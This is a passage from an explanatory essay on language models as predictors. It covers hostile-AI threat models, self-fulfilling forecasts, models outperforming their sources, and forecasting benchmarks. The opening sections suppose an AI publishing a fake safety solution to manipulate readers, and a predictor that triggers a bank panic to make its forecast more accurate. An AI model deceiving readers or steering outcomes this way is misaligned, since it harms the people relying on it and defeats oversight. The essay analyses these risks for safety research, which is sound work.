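The danger arises if the model predicts what a hostile AI would write. Suppose someone asks a model to continue a document presented as a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe. The model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that human researchers will find such a solution within the year. It assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile AI already exists in secret and would publish a fake solution to manipulate readers. If these are the only ways the document could exist, it has about a 91 per cent chance of being fake, and an accurate predictor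 will usually write a fake solution.

This can happen even if the training data contains no hostile superintelligence, as long as the model considers one possible. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent either, although its own ability limits how well it can deceive. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to say what a malicious superintelligence would say. The researcher has only human ability, but nobody should trust their advice.

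Unlike the arguments about subagents, this one doesn't require the predictor to be flawed. It also doesn't contradict Cohen and Hutter's main claim, which is about a system trained to imitate humans. But companies no longer train only on human text, and they ask models to write as an AI assistant. Hubinger and colleagues consider it highly unsafe to ask a powerful predictor to predict itself or another AI. They would rather have it predict what human researchers would write.

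They suggest several ways to make a human author more likely. A user could ask the model to predict text from a world in which a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, leaving human researchers years to work without advanced AI. But if the model's predictions allow for a hostile AI that already exists, they may also allow for that AI having faked the reports of the disaster. This explanation becomes more plausible as the scenario becomes more unlikely.

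Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data and hope that the model learns never to predict an AI. But any text they missed would undermine that lesson, and a hostile AI could persuade humans to write what it wanted.

Requests for less advanced work are safer. If human researchers had a 1 in 10 chance of producing the requested result, the probability of a fake in the earlier example would fall to about 1 per cent. That could still be too high for someone who made many such requests, since a hundred independent ones would produce one fake on average. Hubinger and colleagues think that careful requests might safely draw out work as advanced as the best group of people could produce in perhaps five years under ideal conditions. An AI is almost the only plausible author of anything more advanced than that.

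Their proposal also has a circular weakness, which they acknowledge. Asking a model to predict future research is fairly safe if hostile AI is unlikely, but dangerous if it is likely. Without some way to exclude research written by hostile AI, the method would fail when people most need help.

### Predictions that bring about what they predict

A prediction can also affect the event it describes. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts share prices. If it forecasts a fall and investors sell because of the forecast, prices fall and the prediction comes true. Each investor may be better off selling, even if they would all prefer prices to rise.

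When a prediction influences the outcome, several different predictions may each prove accurate, and some will have a lower average loss than others. Suppose a widely trusted model publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5 per cent, depositors stay calm and the true probability is 5 per cent. If it publishes 98 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the true probability becomes 98 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average loss is 0.29 bits at 5 per cent and 0.14 bits at 98 per cent. A model that chose its forecast to minimise the loss would therefore publish 98 per cent and cause the panic.

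This doesn't require the model to have goals about the distant future, because the panic makes its current prediction more accurate. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a powerful predictor of this kind would push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, and they note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. People reading its predictions could refuse to act on a forecast they disliked, but this would give the model an incentive to find outcomes that only look good to them.

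Pretraining doesn't determine whether a model will behave this way, because the model's predictions never affect the text it trains on. A model that would exploit its influence can therefore have the same loss as one that ignores it. If Cohen and Hutter are right that a subagent would consider only the effects inside its own calculation, the subagent would have no reason to choose the panic. But a predictor that took its influence into account could choose the panic even if its only goal were accuracy.

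One remedy is to ask the model what would happen if nobody read its prediction. People could commit in advance to ignoring some of its outputs, chosen by a truly random number, and ask it to predict those cases. But the model might predict that other AI systems would anticipate its prediction and act on it anyway. It might also account for the chance that a hostile AI had interfered with the random number. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the model would probably have to predict a world that contains no powerful AI.

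## Whether a model can outperform everyone it learned from

Researchers can test for a human ceiling by training a model only on data from people of known skill, then measuring whether it outperforms them. But a model might beat the best individual in its training data and still do nothing that a group of those individuals couldn't do together. Steven Byrnes places the ceiling higher, near the edge of what humanity knows. To pass that ceiling, a model has to get something right that none of its sources knew.

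### Exact copies and averages

Zhang and colleagues use the word "transcendence" for the case in which a model trained only on demonstrators' behaviour scores higher than the best of them. In their mathematical setting, each demonstrator has a probability of giving each possible output in each situation. A reward function scores the outputs, and a demonstrator's overall score is the average reward they earn across a set of test situations. Transcendence means that:

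model's average reward > highest average reward of any demonstrator

The model in this setting has unlimited data and can represent any function, so it reaches the lowest possible loss. It does this by matching the average of the demonstrators' behaviour, because each demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied any given example.

A model that samples at temperature 1 can therefore never transcend, because its score is the average of the demonstrators' scores. If three demonstrators answer 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the questions correctly, the model is right on 60 per cent:

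(40 + 60 + 80) ÷ 3 = 60

A model that exactly copies an evenly mixed group of demonstrators performs at the group's average, so it can't outperform the best demonstrator. The simplest argument for a human ceiling is therefore correct for such a model. But models can be sampled at temperatures other than 1, and real groups don't mix evenly.

### Low temperature as a vote

Near temperature zero, where a model always gives its most probable output, this averaging works like a vote in which each demonstrator divides one vote among the possible outputs and the output with the largest total wins. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model beats the best demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if the winning outputs would beat that demonstrator.

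A model can outperform even a single demonstrator if her mistakes are random. Suppose she knows the answer to every question on a five-option test, but 40 per cent of the time she is distracted and picks an option at random. A fifth of those random picks are right, so she is right 60 + 8 = 68 per cent of the time and gives each of the four wrong options 8 per cent of the time. A model that copies her exactly also scores 68 per cent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 it is right about 95 per cent of the time, and near zero it is almost always right. The model improves on her score without knowing anything she doesn't, because lowering the temperature makes her random mistakes rarer.

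A group can produce the same effect when its members know different things. Suppose ten specialists each know one of ten subjects and guess among five options in the other nine. On a test that covers all the subjects equally, each specialist scores 28 per cent. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and the other nine guess, so on average the right answer gets 28 per cent of the votes and each wrong answer gets 18 per cent. A low-temperature model trained on these votes therefore answers every question correctly.

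The vote can be right even if each voter is usually wrong. In the same position, one chess player might find the best move 45 per cent of the time and otherwise lose a rook, while another finds it equally often but otherwise loses a bishop. When the two players' probabilities are averaged, the best move has 45 per cent and each blunder has 27.5 per cent, so the best move wins the vote.

Voting fails when most people make the same mistake. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the other 40 know that it is Canberra. At temperature 1, a model of the group answers "Canberra" 40 per cent of the time. Near temperature zero, it almost always answers "Sydney". Across a whole test, lowering the temperature helps on questions where people make different mistakes and hurts on questions where most people make the same one. Even if the gains outweigh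 the losses, the model may not outperform the best person it learned from, for example if the most popular answer is right on 75 per cent of questions and that person is right on 80 per cent.

### Chess players and their blunders

Zhang and colleagues tested this theory with their chess models. They started with about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023 and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. An average player is rated about 1500. Each model had 50 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models.

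To get a rating, each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. In this rating system, a player rated 1500 can expect to score more than 90 per cent of the points against one rated 1000. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The other two outperformed the players they learned from only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

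To find the source of the improvement, the researchers then examined 100 games that the weakest players' model had played at low temperature. For every move it made, they sampled 100 moves from the model at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the proportion of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23 to 30 per cent. Much of the benefit came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders that other players would have avoided.

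Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its data was less diverse. In their view, a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000, because mistakes at 1500 are more often shared by everyone at that level. To check this, they took a million games from each data set and measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times. The moves varied less as the rating limit rose.

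This evidence is suggestive but thin. The measurement compares only three data sets, and it leaves out much of the middle of the game because most positions after the sixteenth move occur only once. All three models also ended up with ratings near 1500, so another possible explanation is that a network of this size can't play much better than that from a list of moves without seeing the board.

Maia, the family of chess networks that inspired Zhang and colleagues, shows the same effect. Each network learns to predict the moves of human players at a particular level. Maia 1 learned only from players rated between 1100 and 1200, but it plays at about 1500. Maia's design differs from that of models that read chess as text, so the improvement isn't limited to those models.

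Voting would help less if the demonstrator were a chess engine, as in Cleo Nardo's Stockfish example. A low temperature removes random mistakes, and Stockfish makes few of them. When Stockfish misjudges a type of position, it is likely to misjudge similar positions in the same way.

Zhang and colleagues expected that people might cite their experiment as evidence of coming superintelligence, and they warn that it shows no sign of new abstract reasoning, "but just denoising of errors". The models played better than everyone they learned from, but no better than an average Lichess player.

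### Writers who keep to their subjects

The proof about exact copies assumes that a lawyer and a chemist are equally likely to have written any given sentence about contracts, when in reality the lawyer probably wrote it. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and describes three ways for a model to outperform its sources. In "skill denoising", the model removes its sources' scattered errors. In "skill selection", it answers each question as the people who usually write about that subject would. In "skill generalisation", it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

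For two demonstrators, *a* and *b*, they proved that a model sampling at temperature 1 can beat both only if the following quantity, averaged over the test questions, is above zero:

(*a*'s score − *b*'s score) × (*a*'s share of the text − *b*'s share of the text)

The demonstrator who is better at a question also has to write more of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer answers 90 per cent of legal questions and 30 per cent of chemistry questions correctly, and a chemist does the reverse. On a test split equally between the two subjects, both score 60 per cent.

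| Who wrote the training text | Model's score at temperature 1 | Average of the quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Each wrote half the text on both subjects | 60% | 0 |
| Each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject | 78% | 0.36 |
| Each wrote 80% of the text on the other's subject | 42% | −0.36 |

In the middle row, the model beats both of them without a lower temperature. So an exact copy can outperform everyone it learned from, as long as people write mostly about what they know.

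A positive value doesn't guarantee that the model will outperform everyone it learned from. For example, suppose a lawyer is right on 90 per cent of legal questions and 80 per cent of chemistry questions, and a chemist is right on 30 and 70 per cent. If the lawyer wrote 80 per cent of the legal text and half of the chemistry text, and the chemist wrote the rest, the quantity is 0.18, but the model averages 76.5 per cent across the two subjects and the lawyer averages 85.

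Selection can also correct a common misconception. Suppose 40 people in 100 know Australia's capital, and they write about Australian politics five times as often as the 60 who don't. Then 77 per cent of the statements in the training text name Canberra, and a low-temperature model always gives the right answer. Where ignorant people write more than knowledgeable ones, selection makes the model worse.

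### An invented world

Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas in an invented world, so that their models couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, an online database, and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones. The invented world had about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss". Each simulated expert received its own version of this world, with some facts wrong, and wrote short paragraphs based on it. The researchers then trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the paragraphs and asked it to complete sentences about the true facts.

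In the denoising experiment, each expert had 20 per cent of the facts right, and their mistakes were independent. A model trained on 100 such experts completed more than 80 per cent of the sentences correctly at low temperature. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to that of the experts. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the correct answer and the other 80 were split among many false names, so the correct answer was usually the most common one.

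To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of 1 or 10 per cent of the world. They also controlled how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. With enough experts who mostly wrote about their own areas, the models got nearly every fact right. Accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about other areas.

Selection helps explain why one chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky competently, which few people can. But in these two experiments, at least one expert already knew each correct answer. The generalisation experiment used questions that no expert could answer alone, because each required combining two facts. For example, one expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss, but neither would know who governs the place where Glimmerhold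 died.

For this harder task, the researchers trained a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, on single facts and on 80,000 two-fact examples, each of which lay within one expert's knowledge. It learned the single facts almost perfectly. On new questions that combined two experts' knowledge, it was right 34 per cent of the time, while a shortcut such as naming the most common answer of the right type would score 20 per cent. Training on more varied wordings of the single facts raised its score to 37 per cent. When the model could first write down the intermediate answer, in this case Galadron Abyss, it scored more than 60 per cent.

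Abreu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for a model to learn to combine facts. A model could memorise the two-fact examples one by one, or it could store the single facts and apply a general rule for joining them. The second method takes less storage if:

number of two-fact examples > number of single facts + cost of the joining rule

The experiment used 80,000 examples but at most 54,500 single facts, so storing the facts and joining them should be simpler than storing every example, unless the joining rule takes as much space as 25,500 stored facts. If joining is simpler, a learner that always chose the simplest explanation would answer every new question correctly. The actual score of 34 per cent suggests that real networks are less biased towards simple explanations than the theory assumes, or that they have difficulty looking up two facts in one pass. Writing the intermediate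 answer helps because it breaks a question nobody could answer into two answerable ones.

No expert knew the model's combined answers, but each answer followed from what the experts had written, and a patient reader of all their paragraphs could have worked it out. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", a term they don't define. Byrnes's doubts are about abilities of that kind, which a model can't assemble from pieces that its sources already have.

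### Students of weak teachers

In another kind of experiment, the demonstrator is a single weak model, and a much stronger model learns from it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this arrangement at OpenAI to study how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. They measured how much of the difference the student recovered:

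(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 per cent, and the larger model 90 per cent when trained on correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. Across 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50 per cent. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for keeping its own confident predictions when they differed from the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

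Students recovered less on other tasks. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers, though they could recover more than 40 per cent from teachers close to their own size. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, they usually recovered about 10 per cent.

Unlike the chess models, the students had probably already learned much of what they needed during pretraining. Burns and colleagues describe the weak labels as a way of drawing out that knowledge. A GPT-4 model that beats its GPT-2-level teacher has not beaten everyone it learned from, because its pretraining text included the work of people who are good at these tasks.

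A student can outperform its teacher without pretraining, however. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, studied two-layer networks with a random first layer, where training adjusts only the second. They proved that a student can outperform its teacher just by having many more units, if training stops early enough. They also proved a limit for a much broader class of students, including pretrained ones. The student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does, so a teacher that is barely better than chance can't produce an excellent student.

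A model can outperform the distracted demonstrator because her mistakes vary. If she picked at random 90 per cent of the time, she would be right on only 28 per cent of questions, not much better than the 20 per cent expected from chance. But if she answered the same question many times, the right answer would be her most common one, so a low-temperature copy of her would be perfect. A trained network, by contrast, gives the same wrong answer each time it sees the same input, so repetition doesn't reveal the right one. Human writing contains both kinds of mistake, and voting removes only the kind that varies.

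### A rule with a missing case

A model might correct a shared mistake or fill a gap in its data by working out the right answer from other evidence. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested whether small networks of the kind used in language models can do this. Some critics argue that language models can only predict new cases from their similarity to training examples, so Gray designed a problem in which similarity always leads to the wrong answer.

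The data consists of rows of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. A cell becomes 1 in the next row if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray never graded the network's predictions for one of them.

Suppose the missing pattern is 101. It contains two 1s, so the correct result is 0. The patterns that differ from it by one cell are 001, 111 and 100, and each produces a 1. A system that predicts the missing case from its closest neighbours will therefore get it wrong. Gray proved that several standard methods based on similarity must fail in this way.

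The training data still contains indirect evidence about the missing case. Gray trained the network to predict four rows in succession, using its prediction of each row to predict the next. A wrong result for 101 puts a wrong cell in the next row, which causes errors in later cells that do get graded in training. The missing result can be determined from two successive rows, but not from one.

The networks could recover the missing case, though not reliably at first. Of 80 short training runs covering all eight possible missing patterns, 8 succeeded. Gray then trained longer on patterns that had initially failed, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Two fully successful networks were inspected, and both computed the actual rule. With a more complicated rule that provided more visible evidence, all 10 runs succeeded, but none did when the network predicted only one row at a time.

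This result refutes the claim that such networks can never go beyond similarity. It is weaker evidence about whether language models can make discoveries, because the networks were tiny and the data was free of errors and contained enough information to determine the answer. The source also followed its rule perfectly, so the network could match it but not outperform it. The result supports the claim in *Simulators* that a model can learn the structure its examples jointly imply, including parts that no example shows.

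### Models that stop before a discovery

Science provides a harder test because the evidence for a new theory is usually incomplete. In February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. He considered this a good test of general AI, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

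Researchers have to train such a model from scratch. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears only indirectly on a question.

One of the largest of these historical models is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they propose testing such models on later inventions and ideas, including a 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they don't report results for these.

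Levine and colleagues tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program. They showed the models a few short Python programs and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than similar ones trained on the web, though performance improved slowly with model size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model talkie was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions, but changing one character is only weak evidence of that.

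Michael Hla, an independent researcher, came closer to Hassabis's test with Machina Mirabilis, a model he trained on text from before 1900. According to 张, Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein reach general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it usually failed, and it often imitated the language of old physics without working out how the phenomena were related.

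These tests can mislead in both directions. Modern knowledge can leak into the training text through wrongly dated documents or later introductions to old books, so a model may seem to rediscover something that was in its training text. Talkie, for example, has learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports testing for such leaks by asking TypewriterLM, a model with a cutoff of 1913, and similar models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff suggests a leak.

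Failures are hard to interpret because the models are weak. Levine and colleagues expect to match the original ChatGPT with well over a trillion tokens of historical text, several times as much as talkie had. Scanning errors also make old text harder to learn from. In one of their experiments, models trained on raw scans learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. If a model of this quality can't derive relativity from the physics of 1900, something most physicists of the time didn't do either, that is little evidence of what a much larger model could do.

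### Guesses and discoveries

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks larger language models would fail too. His paper *LLMs can't jump* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from given premises, induction finds a general rule in many observations, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy accepts that a language model might derive the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that Einstein had too few observations to reach those assumptions by induction, and couldn't have deduced them because they were the premises. He considers language models "structurally incapable" of the abduction this required, and proposes giving AI systems models of the physical world for simulating events.

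Zahavy makes a good case that Einstein did more than find a pattern in data. Zahavy's conclusion about language models is less secure, because the human record contains many examples of scientists proposing explanations, and a model can learn to do the same. Hla's model did so when it suggested pulses of light, but telling a good explanation from the many bad ones is harder.

Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, credits AI with real conceptual progress in mathematics but doubts that current models can infer universal laws from sparse data. In July 2026, he and his colleagues gave a model simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, the model learned something from them but produced a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong. This counts against the hope that a predictor will always find the simple theory behind its data,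 because a model can lower its loss with separate approximations and never find the law that would replace them.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) treats discovery as guessing well. For a model, a discovery is a true statement that wasn't in its training data. Many hallucinations weren't in the training data either, but they are false. The paper divides unseen statements into a "frontier" of candidates that existing knowledge makes plausible and a much larger region of arbitrary statements that are almost all false.

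If every candidate on the frontier has a probability of being true between α and β, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods among the model's frontier statements is between α ÷ (1 − α) and β ÷ (1 − β). If α is 10 per cent and β is 50 per cent, that is between one discovery for every nine falsehoods and one for every falsehood. A model that made only the safer statements could have a better ratio, but its discoveries would be more obvious.

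Uzunoglu and colleagues also link discovery to facts that occur exactly once in the training data, which they call monofacts. The reasoning resembles a method for estimating how many species a birdwatcher has yet to see. If 50 of the first 1,000 birds belong to species that she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5 per cent. Similarly, a training set with many monofacts suggests that many true facts are still missing. A model with accurate probabilities should then give more probability to statements it hasn't seen. For a large training set and a model with accurate probabilities, the expected share of its output that consists of discoveries lies approximately between these limits:

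lower limit = α × (1 − leakage) × monofact rate

upper limit = β × monofact rate

The monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents, assuming each document contains one fact. Leakage here means the fraction of the model's unseen statements that fall in the arbitrary region. If the monofact rate is 20 per cent, leakage is 40 per cent and α and β keep their earlier values, discoveries would make up between 1.2 and 10 per cent of the output.

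To test the theory, the researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with specified properties, and changes to DNA sequences that would produce specified patterns of gene regulation. They counted an answer as a discovery only if it exactly matched a finding from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models trained on data with more monofacts made more discoveries. This held for two families of models, different sampling methods and different amounts of reasoning. The diversity of the training data didn't explain the effect, which weakened when repeated training made the models' probabilities less accurate.

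These discoveries go further than denoising or selection, because the training data didn't contain the answers. They are still limited, because the researchers chose the questions and other scientists had already found the answers by the time of the test. Byrnes accepts that language models can take small steps of this kind. Researchers would have to let a model choose its own questions and build on its own answers for a long time, without new human data, to test his stronger claim.

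## Whether models reason about people or copy their reasoning

A model that correctly predicts an unpublished scientific result may have inferred it directly from patterns in the literature, or it may have written out the steps a scientist would take and adopted the scientist's conclusion. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Paul Christiano asked whether models do their most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting what a person would say. The training loss doesn't show which is true, because it depends only on how accurate the predictions are.

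### A forecast and a forecaster

Christiano suggested asking a model about the same news story in two ways. For example, if a rail union has called a strike for Friday, the model could directly predict how the story will continue and give a probability that the trains will stop. Or it could predict the notes an experienced reporter would write while thinking through the dispute. The reporter might recall that the union cancelled its last two strikes, notice that this vote passed by a much wider margin, and settle on 60 per cent. The model would then use the reporter's figure as its own forecast.

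If the reporter's figures prove more accurate over many stories, Christiano would conclude that a significant part of the model's ability comes from predicting people. The model would have learned steps of reasoning from human writing, and these would lead it to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead a person there. If the direct forecasts are more accurate, the model has information about the news that it doesn't get by imitating anyone's reasoning.

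The answer affects how capable models can become and how human their thinking is. A model that relied on copied steps could apply human methods faster and to more material than any person, but it would struggle where those methods fail. People could also read and check much of its thinking. A model that relied on direct prediction wouldn't be limited to human methods. It would do most of its work inside the network, in a form nobody had ever written down, so human-sounding output would be poor evidence that it thought like a human.

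Christiano expected direct forecasting to be better at some things and imitating human steps to be better at others. Direct forecasts draw on a model's unspoken knowledge of news stories, which people lack, but he thought imitating human steps was generally the most useful way to apply models to economically valuable work. A model near the lowest possible loss would gain almost nothing from those steps except a little extra computation. He expected AI to transform the world well before models reached that point, so he considered the question empirical.

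This test is harder to interpret with real models, because a model that writes 200 tokens of notes runs 200 more times before giving its forecast. The extra computation might improve the forecast even if the notes don't match how people reason. To separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the computation, a researcher could compare the reporter's notes with an equally long text that contains no reasoning about the strike.

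### Guessing the next word

For *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction*, Buck Shlegeris and his colleagues built a website in 2022 where players guessed the next token of a random web text, saw the right answer and then guessed the token after it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 per cent of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time on the same collection of texts. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, beat every player. Practice made little difference, since the seven players who each made more than 500 guesses scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

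The researchers also estimated people's perplexity, which is two to the power of the average loss in bits. A predictor with a perplexity of 16 is as uncertain as someone choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Nobody can quickly give probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the researchers showed 54 people pairs of candidate tokens, one from the real text and one from a small model, and asked how likely each was to be correct. People again did worse than small models.

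The perplexity result is less reliable because people are often bad at stating probabilities and some players found the scoring confusing. Unfamiliar tokens may also have lowered players' scores in the first game. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

GPT-2, one of the models in the study, wrote less coherently than people. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to consider every plausible one. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People care whether a model knows the country, but the training loss gives just as much weight to predicting "rainy" and "capital". *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better than people by storing more general knowledge, and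 that they might still be poor at planning.

Language models' skill at predicting words has since become a problem for psychologists who use these models to study reading. People read predictable words faster, so a model whose probabilities resemble a reader's should help explain how long the reader spends on each word. In early studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better, but from about 2022 the relationship reversed. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) argues that models now predict words so much better than people that they have become worse models of human reading.

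They attribute this partly to long-term memory. A model readily completes "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", which many readers don't know. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, and models retain much more of their training text than people do of what they read. Models therefore predict proper names much better than readers do, and the gap is wider for larger models.

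Models also differ from people in short-term memory, because readers lose track of earlier words while a model can use everything in its context. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words probabilities close to one, far better than people can predict them. Readers also struggle to work out who ate the malt in "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", but models' probabilities don't reflect that difficulty. In several studies, models matched human reading times better when researchers restricted the models' access to earlier words.

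Oh and Linzen consider this evidence preliminary, since much of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory. It supports Christiano's view that direct prediction can draw on knowledge people lack. But it mostly shows that models have better memory, and a reader with an encyclopedia and time to reread might close much of the gap without reasoning any better.

### Predicting the results of studies

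Memorised facts are less useful for predicting a new result. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), Luo, Rechardt and colleagues took 200 recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each with a different result. They asked language models and 171 neuroscientists to pick the real one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The models averaged 81.4 per cent and the neuroscientists 63.4 per cent. The neuroscientists' score rose to 66.2 per cent when counting only answers from those who rated their expertise on the abstract highest.

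The test, called BrainBench, measures direct prediction, since the models didn't write out any reasoning. The researchers measured how predictable each version was for a model and counted the more predictable one as its choice. Base models did better than versions of them trained for conversation. Abstracts that were difficult for one model also tended to be difficult for the others, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the correlation with what people found difficult was only 0.15. This suggests that the models reached their answers differently from the experts.

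The models might have memorised the abstracts or noticed odd wording in the altered ones. Luo and colleagues found no sign of memorisation. The models also did much worse when shown only the sentences that gave the result, so they were using the background and methods too. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on scientific text in reverse order, which is not how people learn neuroscience, also excelled at BrainBench.

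The ability may extend beyond neuroscience. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, "Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments".

BrainBench is good evidence that direct prediction can outperform experts in their own field. But neuroscientists rarely practise choosing between two results, which is also easier than predicting an experiment's result without being given options.

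### Forecasts of events

Superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting world events, are harder to beat. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

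Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the benchmark compared AI systems that kept improving with people who were no longer competing. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time.

Another weakness, as Dominus (2026) pointed out, is that a program could have outscored hundreds of forecasters on the market questions by copying the current market price. Forecasters see that price, but 442 of those with enough results to test did worse than it, and neither Cassi's system nor the superforecasters clearly beat it.

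The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest in which people and AI systems forecast the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The team's score relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie, rose from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer difference is too small to show that either side was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

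In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville doubted that models could compete with the best human forecasters. By August 2026 he had changed his mind, writing in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that forecasting agents are "no longer just roleplaying" and can reason through questions like a skilled human. He has worked with an AI forecasting company, but the Metaculus results support his view that the agents are now close to the best people.

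Forecasting systems have so far roughly matched the best human forecasters, as one might expect if they had copied good human reasoning. But models beat neuroscientists by a wide margin when they predicted directly. This contrast is only weak evidence about Christiano's question. Forecasting systems can search for news, and superforecasters are exceptionally good at prediction, which neuroscientists don't need to be. Developers also use rewards to train many current models to reason, so the models' written reasoning no longer comes purely from imitating people.

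### What the written steps add

A better test would be to ask the same model the same questions with and without written reasoning, often called a chain of thought. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* cites a paper whose title gives its main finding, that a chain of thought helps mostly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. If that finding also holds for forecasting news, the reporter's notes would add little to a direct forecast of the strike.

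One plausible explanation is that each step in a calculation depends on the one before, so writing down intermediate results helps, as it did in Abreu and colleagues' invented world. A strike forecast depends more on weighing many uncertain signs together, which a network may be able to do in one pass.

The steps people write down can also affect what a model can learn. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes research arguing that a model can learn some multi-step tasks from text that shows each step, but not from text that gives only the answers.

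The answer to Christiano's question may therefore vary by subject. Written steps seem important in mathematics, while models can recognise a plausible neuroscience result without them. The importance of written steps doesn't show that they have to be human ones, because a model can read back and use any helpful intermediate result it writes.

### One researcher's way of thinking

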